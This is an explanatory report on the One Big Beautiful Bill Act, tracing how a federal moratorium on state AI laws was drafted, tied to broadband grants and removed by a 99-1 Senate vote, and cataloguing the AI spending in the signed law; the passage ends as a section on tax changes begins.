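# The One Big Beautiful Bill Act and the removed ban on state AI laws

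## May 2025: the House passes a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act is a United States budget law, mostly about taxes and spending, that President Donald Trump signed on July 4, 2025. For about seven weeks, drafts of the bill also contained a moratorium that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives passed the bill with the moratorium on May 22. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it, so it never became law.

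A moratorium like this is a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) distinguishes express preemption, which Congress writes into a statute, from implied preemption, which courts infer from a statute's structure and purpose. The House text was express preemption. Courts have sometimes read express preemption clauses narrowly, presuming that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless its purpose is clear. But the Supreme Court suggested in 2016 that this presumption does not apply in express preemption cases, and several federal appeals courts have adopted that view.

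The moratorium was part of a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Other contested legislation usually needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. The Senate limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. Under the Byrd rule, which dates from the 1980s and is named after Senator Robert Byrd, a senator can object to a provision that changes neither spending nor revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its policy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) describes the procedure. The parliamentarian, a Senate official, advises the presiding officer on the objection. If the presiding officer sustains it, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Overriding the objection takes 60 votes. The rule does not bind the House, so House Republicans could pass the moratorium without satisfying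 it.

Congress had not passed a general AI law, but it had just passed a narrow one, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in the week of the House vote. The act requires internet platforms to remove sexually explicit images, including AI-generated ones, of people who did not consent to them, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a news report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

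Meanwhile, states led by both Republicans and Democrats had passed AI laws piecemeal, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025). In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025), Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and an opponent of the moratorium, lists Colorado's broad act on high-risk AI, a Utah law requiring certain businesses to tell consumers that they are dealing with generative AI, and a California law, then due to take effect in 2026, on disclosing training data. Seventeen states let people opt out of automated profiling under their privacy laws. Tennessee protected performers' voices from simulation, and Maryland required its own agencies to assess high-risk AI. Half the states had laws on AI deepfakes in political campaigns, according to a tracker kept by the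 watchdog group Public Citizen and cited by Fortune (2025).

### Section 43201 as the committee published it

The moratorium first appeared on Sunday, May 11, as section 43201 of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025).

Subsection (a) would have given the Department of Commerce $500 million, available until September 2035, to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI and automation. States would have received none of the money, because subsection (b) limited it to replacing the department's old business systems, adopting AI models that make its operations more efficient, and improving its cybersecurity.

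The moratorium, in subsection (c), would have barred any state "or political subdivision thereof" from enforcing a law or regulation "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from enactment. Political subdivisions include cities and counties, so the ban would have covered the ordinances against rent-setting algorithms in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, though Cantwell thought they were unlikely to. She also assumed in her summary that private lawsuits would have stopped. The text is unclear on this, because it bars enforcement by a state, which a private plaintiff is not, but its exceptions list "civil liability" among the burdens that states could not impose.

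Those exceptions protect a law or regulation that meets four conditions, which the print letters (A) to (D):

- (A) Its "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI or make AI easier to deploy.
- (B) Its "primary purpose and effect" is to streamline licensing, zoning, procurement or similar procedures in a way that helps people adopt AI.
- (C) It puts no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, liability, taxes and so on) unless federal law imposes that requirement, or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on non-AI systems that do a comparable job.
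- (D) It charges no fee or bond, except a reasonable, cost-based one that treats AI like comparable systems.

Subsection (d) defined the ban's terms very broadly. An "artificial intelligence system" was any hardware or software, including any tool, application, utility or data system, that relied on AI even in part. An automated decision system was any computation based on AI, machine learning, a statistical model or data analysis that produced a simple result, such as a score, recommendation or classification, "to materially influence or replace human decision making". That definition covers a good deal of ordinary statistics. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* gives the example of a city that uses data to decide which buildings to inspect first. In IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level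 powers*, Steve Elkins, the Minnesota legislator who wrote his state's privacy law, said he expected to lose its provisions on profiling even though they never mention artificial intelligence.

### What changed before the House vote

The committee approved its text 29–24 on May 14 after rejecting an amendment by Frank Pallone, Democrat of New Jersey, to remove the moratorium, according to Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, told Privacy Daily that the language came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and members of the House's AI task force (*House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*, 2025).

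The Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Spectrum Provisions in the House Reconciliation Bill (H.R. 1)* (2025) reports that the Budget Committee voted down the wider bill on May 16 and approved a modified version on May 18, which the full House passed 215–214 on May 22. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to have the moratorium removed but lost in the Rules Committee. Most of the attention went to the bill's tax and spending provisions.

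The official text of what passed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1*. Its section 43201 differs from the committee print as follows.

| | Committee print, May 11 | House text, May 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that states could not enforce | Those "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems | Those "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" such models and systems "entered into interstate commerce" |
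| Criminal laws | No exemption | Exempt "to the extent that" a violation carries a criminal penalty |
| Easing deployment; streamlining procedures | A law must do both | A law must do one or the other |
| Definition of an AI system | Includes "software" and "application" | Omits both words |
| Commerce Department money | Available until September 2035 | Available until September 2034 |

The most important exemption was the criminal one. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that it came after talks with consumer protection groups and was partly meant to keep laws against child sexual abuse material enforceable. Prosecutors could still have charged someone for making such images with AI. The exemption also left a loophole, because as written it would have let a state keep enforcing almost any AI rule by adding a criminal penalty to it.

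The other edits probably changed less. Nearly every commercial AI product enters interstate commerce, so the interstate commerce phrase would mainly have spared systems that a state builds for itself. Cantwell made the same distinction, with states keeping their rules on AI that they develop but losing their rules on buying commercial AI. The definition of AI systems dropped "software" but kept "tool" and "data system", and the separate definition of an AI model still covered software. In August 2026, Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* (2026) argued that the House text would have stopped towns from limiting AI data centers. The word "hardware", which also remained in the definition, gives that reading some support, though a court would first have had to accept that a limit on a building regulates the AI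 inside it.

### Colorado's AI Act and an ordinary fraud law

Colorado's AI Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), was the first broad state law of its kind. As of May 2025, it was due to take effect in February 2026, though the state later delayed it. The act covers "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance, schooling or health care. Companies that develop or deploy these systems must take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the act defines as unlawful differential treatment or impact resulting from the use of AI. Developers must document their training data and the foreseeable risks. Deployers must run a risk-management policy, carry out impact assessments and tell people when AI plays a substantial part in a decision about them. If the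 decision goes against someone, the deployer must give reasons and offer a chance to appeal. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

Suppose a company sells a loan-scoring tool to Colorado banks, the tool unlawfully turns down applicants from one ethnic group, and the company never documented the risk. The attorney general sues under the state's AI Act. The suit fails under the House text because the act specifically regulates AI systems, the company sells its tool commercially, and no exemption applies. The act's purpose is to protect applicants, not to ease deployment. Its documentation duties do not come from federal law, and they do not treat comparable systems alike, since a bank that scores loans without AI has no such duties. The criminal exemption does not apply because the penalty is a civil fine.

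Now suppose the same company advertised its tool as independently tested for bias when nobody had tested it, and the attorney general sued under an ordinary consumer-fraud law. The suit would most likely go ahead, because such a law forbids false claims about any product, whether or not it uses AI. Obernolte took the same view at a House hearing on May 21, where he said that states would be free to use fraud laws that do not target AI specifically.

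The exemption for generally applicable laws is less secure than the moratorium's supporters allowed. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a detailed defense by a University of Texas law fellow and a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, treats each exception as sufficient on its own, so that a generally applicable law survives on that ground alone. But the text the U.S. House of Representatives passed joins the conditions with "and", so a law must ease deployment or streamline procedures, impose no special requirement on AI, and charge no special fee. Read literally, the text would not exempt a fraud law, because such a law does not exist to ease the deployment of AI. Between May 11 and May 22, the drafters changed one "and" in the list to "or" but left the others in place.

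A court might still reject the literal reading, because it would leave the words about generally applicable laws with almost no effect. If the court accepts that reading, the fraud suit survives only if the ban doesn't cover it in the first place, which depends on the meaning of "regulating", a word the bill does not define. Frazier and Thierer note that the presumption against preemption might push courts toward a narrow meaning, but that presumption has offered little support since 2016. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, thought that states could reasonably read one exception as saving their privacy laws, but she warned in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025), "We can't count on the fact that courts will see it this way".

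A state that follows the advice to write neutral laws could still violate the moratorium. Frazier and Thierer suggest that, instead of passing a law on AI discrimination in lending, a state might strengthen its anti-discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems". But automated decision systems are one of the three things the moratorium forbids states to regulate. To be safe, such a law would have to cover human loan officers as well.

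### The arguments for and against

Supporters argued that conflicting state rules would be expensive to comply with. Frazier and Thierer point to then-pending bills in New York and Illinois that would each have required AI developers to file reports and undergo outside audits on that state's own terms. They argue that a large company can absorb this but a startup facing several such regimes may not. Obernolte likewise presented the moratorium as help for small firms. He added that state legislators grow attached to their own frameworks and then resist a national one, as he said they had done with privacy law. Guthrie said that the country needed a single national standard. The idea also had some Democratic support, reportedly including from Jared Polis, the governor who had signed Colorado's act, though he wanted a shorter period.

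Supporters of the ban also cited competition with China, an argument that IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* covered at the time of the committee vote. That argument depends on state laws slowing American developers down, which was hard to show in May 2025 because few of the laws had taken effect.

The number supporters cited most was 1,000 bills. Frazier and Thierer put the total at more than 1,000 AI-related bills introduced in the first five months of 2025, nearly all of them in the states. *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025), from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, supports that figure, with a count of 1,064 in the 2025 sessions. The Markup had a lower figure, nearly 600 in 45 states. Far fewer bills became law. MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws*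 counted 99 AI-related state laws passed in 2024 and 61 enacted in 2025 by the middle of May. Those 61 laws equal about 6 percent of the 1,064 bills. The share for the full year would be higher, since many legislatures were still sitting, but most of the bills were never going to become law.

"AI-related" is also a loose label. One of the laws that MultiState reported stops Hawaii from using facial recognition in automated traffic enforcement, which places no burden on companies that build language models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that Congress should judge the burden by the laws states had enacted. That seems right, but two or three demanding laws in large states could still create the conflicting rules that the ban's supporters feared, regardless of the other thousand bills.

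Opponents' main objection was that the House would block state rules without replacing them. The advocacy group ARI (2025) made this case, as did a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general. Their letter called the moratorium "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms" (Route Fifty, *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium*, 2025). Before the bill reached the Senate, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee said at a hearing on deepfakes that there could be no moratorium until Congress had passed its own protections.

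Frazier and Thierer answer that there would have been no vacuum, because fraud, civil rights and product-defect law already apply to AI. This is a fair reply for harms that people can sue over afterwards, provided courts read the exceptions as they do. It is a weaker reply for rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as Colorado's impact assessments, which exist because rejected applicants often cannot tell that an algorithm was involved. Their best precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, in which Congress stopped states from taxing internet access and did not create a federal tax to replace the state ones. But that freeze covered one kind of tax and initially ran for three years, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, while the House proposed a ten-year freeze for a whole technology.

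Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the May 21 hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI on their own, but Europe had adopted a common AI law. Obernolte hoped a pause would lead Congress to write a national law, though it might not have. Technology companies were asking for a national law largely to escape the state laws, and a ten-year moratorium would have let them do so immediately, leaving them less reason to push for one.

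Some critics also doubted that the moratorium was constitutional. Under the anti-commandeering doctrine, which courts derive from the Tenth Amendment, Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state governments. The House text was addressed to states. Hung (2026) examines the moratorium under that doctrine. No court had to rule on the moratorium.

The Byrd rule was the more immediate threat to the ban. The Markup reported in May that Republicans might defend the ban as necessary for carrying out the $500 million program. According to the Congressional Research Service, a provision can qualify as a term or condition of federal spending if removing it would change how much the government spends. But the Commerce Department would have received the same $500 million for the same computers without the ban. In June, Senate Republicans redrafted the ban as a condition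 on federal broadband money.

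## June to July 1, 2025: the Senate ties the ban to broadband money, then removes it

The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, published its version of the ban on June 5. This version replaced the House's outright ban with a section on the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet access. By June 2025 the Commerce Department had "obligated" BEAD's $42.45 billion, meaning it had formally committed a share to each state. States still needed federal approval of their final plans before they could build anything with the money.

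The Byrd rule explains why a ban on AI laws ended up in a broadband program. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) says the Senate redrafted the House text because it was likely to break the rule. Even a large budget effect might not have saved that text. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, pointed out that in 2021 the parliamentarian advised that the budget effects of a higher minimum wage were merely incidental, although the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected them to be substantial.

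A condition on a grant to states is easier to defend, since only the states that receive the money must meet it. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared the Senate version on the weekend of June 21. By then Cruz had renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and set aside $25 million for "master services agreements", bulk-purchase terms that federal officials would negotiate with suppliers of AI infrastructure. Sources told Axios (2025) that this money helped the provision pass the test. Democratic staff added that the CBO had found that individual parts of the section had a small budget effect.

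MacDonough then reopened the review. According to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025), the draft did not make clear whether the condition applied to $500 million in new money or to all of BEAD. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposed the ban, called the second review "unusual but wonderful". On June 27, Senate Democrats announced that MacDonough would let the provision stay in the bill if its conditions covered only the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz said the issue was settled, but the two sides kept arguing about whether the text met that requirement.

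### How the condition worked

The section added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend it on infrastructure for AI as well as on broadband. Three subsections connected the money to state AI laws:

- Subsection (q) contained the ban, in nearly the same words as the House text.
- Subsection (p) stopped the Commerce Department from committing money to a state that was violating (q).
- Subsection (g) let the department "deobligate" a state's grant, or take back money it had already committed, if the state violated (q).

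The drafters narrowed all three during June. The table compares the June 5 wording, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Senate’s AI Ban Applies to Every State* (2025), with the last version, an amendment in the June 30 Congressional Record (2025).

| | June 5 text | June 30 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| (q): who must stop enforcing AI laws | Any "eligible entity", which means any state | Any state that has received a commitment of new money |
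| (p): what a violating state cannot get | Any further BEAD money | Any of the new $500 million |
| (g): who can lose a grant | Any state that violates (q) | A state that took new money and violates (q) |
| (g): what it can lose | "grant funds awarded" | "grant funds awarded" |
| Length | Ten years | Five years |

The last version also required states that took new money to certify that their contractors used the federal master services agreements or paid no more than they would under those agreements.

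### Three readings of the text

Cruz interpreted the bill as putting only the new money at stake. According to a Senate Commerce Committee summary, the condition applied "if - and only if" a state chose to take part of the $500 million. When Broadband Breakfast asked whether states that refused would keep their existing grants, Cruz's office replied that the CBO had confirmed they would (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*, 2025). But the CBO estimates what bills cost, and its assumptions would not bind a court or the Commerce Department.

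The Center for American Progress argued that the June 5 text bound every state, including those that took no money. Subsection (q) banned enforcement by any "eligible entity" and did not mention funding. On this reading, (p) and (g) were only ways of enforcing a ban that already applied nationwide. That is the most natural reading of the June 5 wording, but it no longer fit the text once the drafters limited (q) in late June to states that received new money.

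Bullock and Arnold (2025), of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, took a third view of the late-June draft in *The AI Moratorium*. They accepted that a state could avoid the ban by refusing the new money, but argued that a state that took any of it and later violated the ban, even by accident, could lose its entire BEAD grant. This was because (g) allowed the department to withdraw "grant funds" without limiting this to the new funds. They also saw a risk for states that refused. If the department took back an old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, the state would have to accept the ban to get the money again.

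In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell argued that the late-June draft would freeze even existing grants, because states had not yet passed the money on to the companies that would build the networks. She thought the freeze would last until states certified that they had stopped enforcing their AI laws. Her example was Utah, which had a $317 million grant and a law on disclosing the use of generative AI. Bullock and Arnold read (p) more narrowly, as covering only new money and later appropriations.

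The June 30 wording settled part of this in Cruz's favor. Subsection (p) now covered only the $500 million, so money that the department took back and reissued would no longer come with the ban. States that refused the new money no longer had to certify anything. Joining was formally voluntary, as Cruz said, but (g) still allowed the department to take back a participating state's whole grant, not just the new money. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) described the clause the same way.

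Cantwell answered that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could make joining compulsory in practice. Lutnick still had to approve each state's spending plan, and she argued that he could refuse any plan that left out the new money. Cruz's office said that she was "still wrong". The amendment did not explicitly give Lutnick that power, so Cantwell's argument depended on how aggressively he would use the existing approval process.

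### Lawsuits by AI companies

Bullock and Arnold also thought that companies could probably enforce the ban themselves. Subsection (q) said that a participating state may not enforce its AI laws, and it did not limit the remedy to withdrawing the grant. They compared the subsection with the Airline Deregulation Act, which uses similar language to override state law. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court let airlines use that act to block state enforcement. An AI company could likewise have asked a federal court to declare a state law unenforceable before the state sued, or raised the ban as a defense afterwards.

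This would have made the ban much harder for a state to ignore. A sympathetic commerce secretary might choose not to withdraw a grant but could not stop a company from going to court.

It also created a second Byrd rule problem, according to Arnold and Bullock (2025) in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*. A state's promise to stop enforcing its AI laws can be a condition of a grant, but a right to sue, given to companies that are not parties to the grant, is harder to describe as one. Arnold and Bullock thought the drafters could fix this by making loss of the new money the only penalty. The June 30 amendment contains no such limit, and the parliamentarian does not appear to have ruled on the point.

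### What California would have gained and risked

California's BEAD grant was about $1.9 billion, or 4.5 percent of the program, according to Adams (2025) in *Budget Bill’s Ban on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Draws States’ Ire*. If the Commerce Department had divided the new $500 million in the same proportions, California would have received about $22 million, or about $21 million after the set-aside for master services agreements.

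If California took the $22 million and then enforced its law on disclosing AI training data, it would lose the $22 million under Cruz's reading. Under Bullock and Arnold's reading, it could lose the whole $1.9 billion, and a company could also ask a court to block the law. The Center for American Progress read the June 5 text to mean that California could not lawfully enforce the law even if it had refused the money.

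The ratio of old money to new would be the same for every state, at 85 to 1. Utah would have gained less than $4 million and put $317 million at risk. Few states that cared about their AI laws would have taken that deal if they were really free to refuse it.

Cruz's spokesperson asked senators whether they wanted their constituents "subjected to the laws and mandates of California and Colorado". But if the program was voluntary, California could turn down $22 million and keep all its AI laws. Critics quoted by Adams thought California might even give up the full $1.9 billion, since the state's annual budget is about $327 billion. Lutnick, who would have run the program, posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", which a voluntary program would not do. His post did not describe the program as optional, and Cantwell cited it as evidence that the administration meant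 to apply the ban everywhere.

### The lobbying on each side

The ban was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also backed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulation.

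The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* lists supporters including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Retail Federation and the Club for Growth, a conservative group. In several of the statements, supporters praise a national pause and hardly mention grants. The Consumer Technology Association, for instance, asked senators to preserve "the 10-year moratorium on the enforcement of state and local" AI laws. That request was closer to what the House had passed than to the optional program Cruz was describing.

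Opposition to the ban was unusually broad. Besides the 40 attorneys general who had written in May, it included state legislators from all 50 states and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors' letter. Cantwell's list of opponents ranged from the AFL-CIO, a labor federation, to the conservative Heritage Foundation. It also included an op-ed from Anthropic, so AI companies were not united.

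Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress. One was Megan Garcia of Florida, who was suing an AI chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide. She called the moratorium "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

Republican states had their own laws to protect. Texas had just passed a broad AI law that would probably have cost the state its share of the new money, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Tennessee's attorney general said the ban still endangered the state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had objected to the ban since May. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Hawley had also opposed it.

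### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn announced a deal with Cruz that cut the pause from ten years to five. Under the deal, several kinds of state law could stay in force, including those on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

The amendment also fixed a flaw in the House text, which, if read literally, exempted an ordinary fraud law only if that law also made AI easier to deploy. Under the amendment, a law could qualify either by making AI easier to deploy or by being generally applicable, so an ordinary fraud law would have been much more clearly exempt.

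But the amendment added that a generally applicable law was exempt only if it could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" while reasonably carrying out its broader purposes. The amendment did not define such a burden.

A bill then pending in New York, for example, would have required chatbot companies to give users a suicide hotline number when a conversation turned to self-harm. New York could argue that this was a child safety law, one of the kinds the amendment named. A chatbot company could answer that the amendment listed child safety laws only as examples of "generally applicable" laws, and that a law covering only chatbots is not generally applicable. Even if New York won that argument, the company could claim that the requirement was a disproportionate burden because other websites did not have to meet it.

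Cantwell made a broader version of this objection in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. Dozens of state attorneys general were suing Meta over features they said were designed to addict teenagers. Social media feeds use algorithms to choose what people see, so Meta might have argued that its feeds were automated decision systems and that the lawsuits unduly burdened them. Cantwell said the states and parents would have to prove otherwise. That part of her claim is uncertain because the amendment does not assign the burden of proof. Still, companies would have had a new defense to try in any state that took the money.

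She also pointed to robocall laws, some decades old. Arkansas, for example, has restricted automatic dialing for telemarketing since 1981. Such a law treats automatic dialing differently from manual dialing, so it might not count as generally applicable. The definition of an automated decision system was broad enough to make this a real concern.

Blackburn had said on Sunday that the deal would protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", but she abandoned it within 24 hours. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session* attributes the reversal to an outcry from child safety advocates, Republican governors and House Republicans, who thought the exemptions were too weak. In a statement on Monday night, Blackburn said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". As in May,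 she wanted Congress to pass its own rules on children's safety and online privacy before it blocked the states' rules. She then joined Cantwell in offering amendment 2814, which removed the whole section, including the $500 million.

### The 99–1 vote

The amendment came up shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, during an all-night series of votes on the budget bill. Cruz told the Senate that the compromise would have "passed easily" and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He blamed its collapse on outside interests, naming China, California's governor Gavin Newsom and several left-wing groups, but not the Republican governors. He then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted.

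Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. The result, logged at 4:24 a.m., was 99 to 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only no vote (Senate Press Gallery floor log, 2025).

The margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Cruz, who had spent a month trying to pass it, voted to remove it. The compromise had failed by then, so senators had little to gain by voting to keep the older text, with its ten-year pause, over the objections of governors and attorneys general from their own party. Republican leaders also needed almost every Republican vote for the budget bill, and some conservatives were reluctant to support it with the ban included.

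The senators who had committed themselves give a better estimate of the firm opposition. Blackburn, Hawley and Johnson had publicly opposed the ban, and two more Republicans, Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, cosponsored the amendment to remove it. Together with the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus, they made 52, barely enough to remove the section. Some of the five might have accepted the compromise if Blackburn had stayed with it, so Cruz's claim that it would have passed is plausible but untested.

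Tillis did not explain his vote during the debate, in which only Cruz and Blackburn spoke. Two days earlier he had announced that he would not run for reelection, which he said gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit". That may explain why he was willing to vote alone, but not why he wanted to keep the section. The Senate passed the wider bill at 12:02 that afternoon, 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. Tillis was one of three Republicans who voted against it.

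## July 4, 2025: what the signed law says about AI and what it left to the states

After the Senate passed the bill 51–50, it went back to the House because both chambers have to pass the same text. House Republicans who still wanted the moratorium could have tried to restore it, but that would have required another Senate vote, and Trump was asking for the bill by July 4. The House accepted the Senate's text unchanged on July 3, by 218 votes to 214, and Trump signed it the next day. *Public Law 119-21* (U.S. Congress, 2025), the official record, dates both votes slightly earlier because it uses legislative days, which can run past midnight.

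### What Congress left out

The final text that the House of Representatives sent to the president contains no ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate's version of the ban was in Title IV, which covers commerce, science and transportation. In the final text, that title ends at section 40011, which takes back $850 million from a fund for wireless supply chains.

The signed law also omitted the extra $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure. It left the original BEAD program in place, and states did not have to promise anything about their AI laws to keep their grants.

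The signed law leaves out two other AI provisions from the House bill. One is the $500 million for the Commerce Department's computer systems. The other would have required the health department to start using AI by 2027 to find improper Medicare payments, according to ETO (2025), a Georgetown University project that catalogs AI laws.

The word "moratorium" still appears in the Act, in the titles of sections 71101, 71102 and 71111, but those sections are unrelated to AI. They delay federal rules on enrollment in Medicaid and related programs and on staffing in nursing homes.

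### AI spending in the Act

The table lists eight items that name AI and specify an amount for it. Seven are in Title II, the defense title, and add up to $1.534 billion. The eighth is $150 million for the Energy Department, which brings the total to $1.684 billion.

| Section | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 20002 | $450 million | Autonomy and AI in naval shipbuilding |
| 20005 | $250 million | "the advancement of the artificial intelligence ecosystem" |
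| 20005 | $250 million | Cyber Command's AI work |
| 20005 | $145 million | AI for one-way attack drones and naval systems |
| 20005 | $124 million | AI at the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees military test ranges |
| 20006 | $200 million | Automation and AI to speed up audits of the Defense Department |
| 20008 | $115 million | AI for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons |
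| 50404 | $150 million | Scientific data and "self-improving" AI models |

The defense items are one line each, so the military has a lot of freedom in how it spends the money. For example, the Act does not define "artificial intelligence ecosystem".

The total also leaves out a lot of military spending that probably involves AI. Section 20002 provides about $4.9 billion for unmanned surface and underwater vessels, though those items don't mention AI. Section 20005 adds $500 million to prevent delays in delivering "attritable autonomous military capabilities", meaning autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in combat. How much of this counts as AI spending depends on how the military builds the vessels and weapons.

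The Act mentions AI in two civilian programs without reserving a fixed share of their money for it. Section 90004 provides $6.168 billion for border security, including inspection equipment that uses AI to look for drugs. In one of the Act's few rules about AI, the section also bars Customs and Border Protection from spending this money on surveillance towers along the land borders unless the agency has tested and accepted them as autonomous. It defines an autonomous system as one that uses AI or other algorithms to detect and track things in real time and can adjust its operation without continuous human control.

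Section 71401 creates a $50 billion program for rural health care. States must spend their share on at least three activities from a list that includes helping rural hospitals adopt technologies such as remote monitoring, robotics and AI. Half of the money is split equally among participating states, so if all 50 take part, each gets $500 million over five years from that half alone, as much as the Senate's AI section offered to all the states together. Section 71401 lets the federal administrator set further terms for the grants, but it does not itself require states to give up any AI laws.

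### What section 50404 has paid for

Section 50404 requires the Department of Energy (DOE) to have its national laboratories work with industry to clean and organize the labs' scientific data so that developers can train AI on it. The department must also "initiate seed efforts" for self-improving AI models for science and engineering. Researchers would get access to the models through an "American science cloud", a shared system of government, university and private computing. Under the section, the data could be used to design better microelectronics and the models to develop new energy technologies.

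The section does not define "self-improving". In AI safety, the term often refers to systems that improve their own design, possibly faster than people can supervise them. DOE may mean something more modest. Darío Gil, the official in charge of the work, told a House committee in December 2025 that the department had built workflows in which supercomputers run experiments autonomously and iterate on the results. Still, the section would allow more ambitious work, and it requires no safety testing of the models.

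DOE moved quickly because the money was available only until September 30, 2026. *The American Science Cloud (AmSC)* (2025), a call for proposals that DOE issued on August 22, gave the department's laboratories just over three weeks to apply. DOE offered $40 million from the Act and told applicants to describe what they could add if the budget grew to $75 million. The winning laboratories would build the computing system, and a separate consortium would work on the models.

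The awards came on December 10, as part of a package of more than $320 million. DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) credits the "Working Families Tax Cut", the administration's later name for the Act, along with the department's other appropriations. Four laboratories shared the $40 million for the science cloud, and Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois received $30 million to lead the models consortium, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025). The consortium has since chosen its first "seed" teams from national laboratories, universities and companies. One team will use AI to help develop scientific software, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon*.

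The rest of the money is harder to trace. *Department of Energy Announces $87 Million for AI investments*, which DOE filed under the bill's number, lists further projects, including automated biology laboratories and data labeling for nuclear physics. Together with the science cloud and the models consortium, these come to $157 million, which is $7 million more than section 50404 provided, so the section cannot have paid for everything. Zhang also notes that in 2024, before the Act existed, DOE had invited applications for some of the December awards.

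The awards support the Genesis Mission, a program Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. The order provided no money. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said the Act had helped "kickstart" the program. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, supported the program but warned that the administration's cuts to DOE research would hurt it.

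The department's next budget request gives her some support. DOE's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* asks Congress to keep funding the science cloud and the consortium, so both may continue after the Act's money runs out. But it would also cut the Office of Science's budget from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion, a reduction more than seven times what section 50404 provided.

### Tax changes that matter to AI companies

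The Act's tax provisions are probably worth more to large AI companies than its AI spending, although they apply to other industries too.

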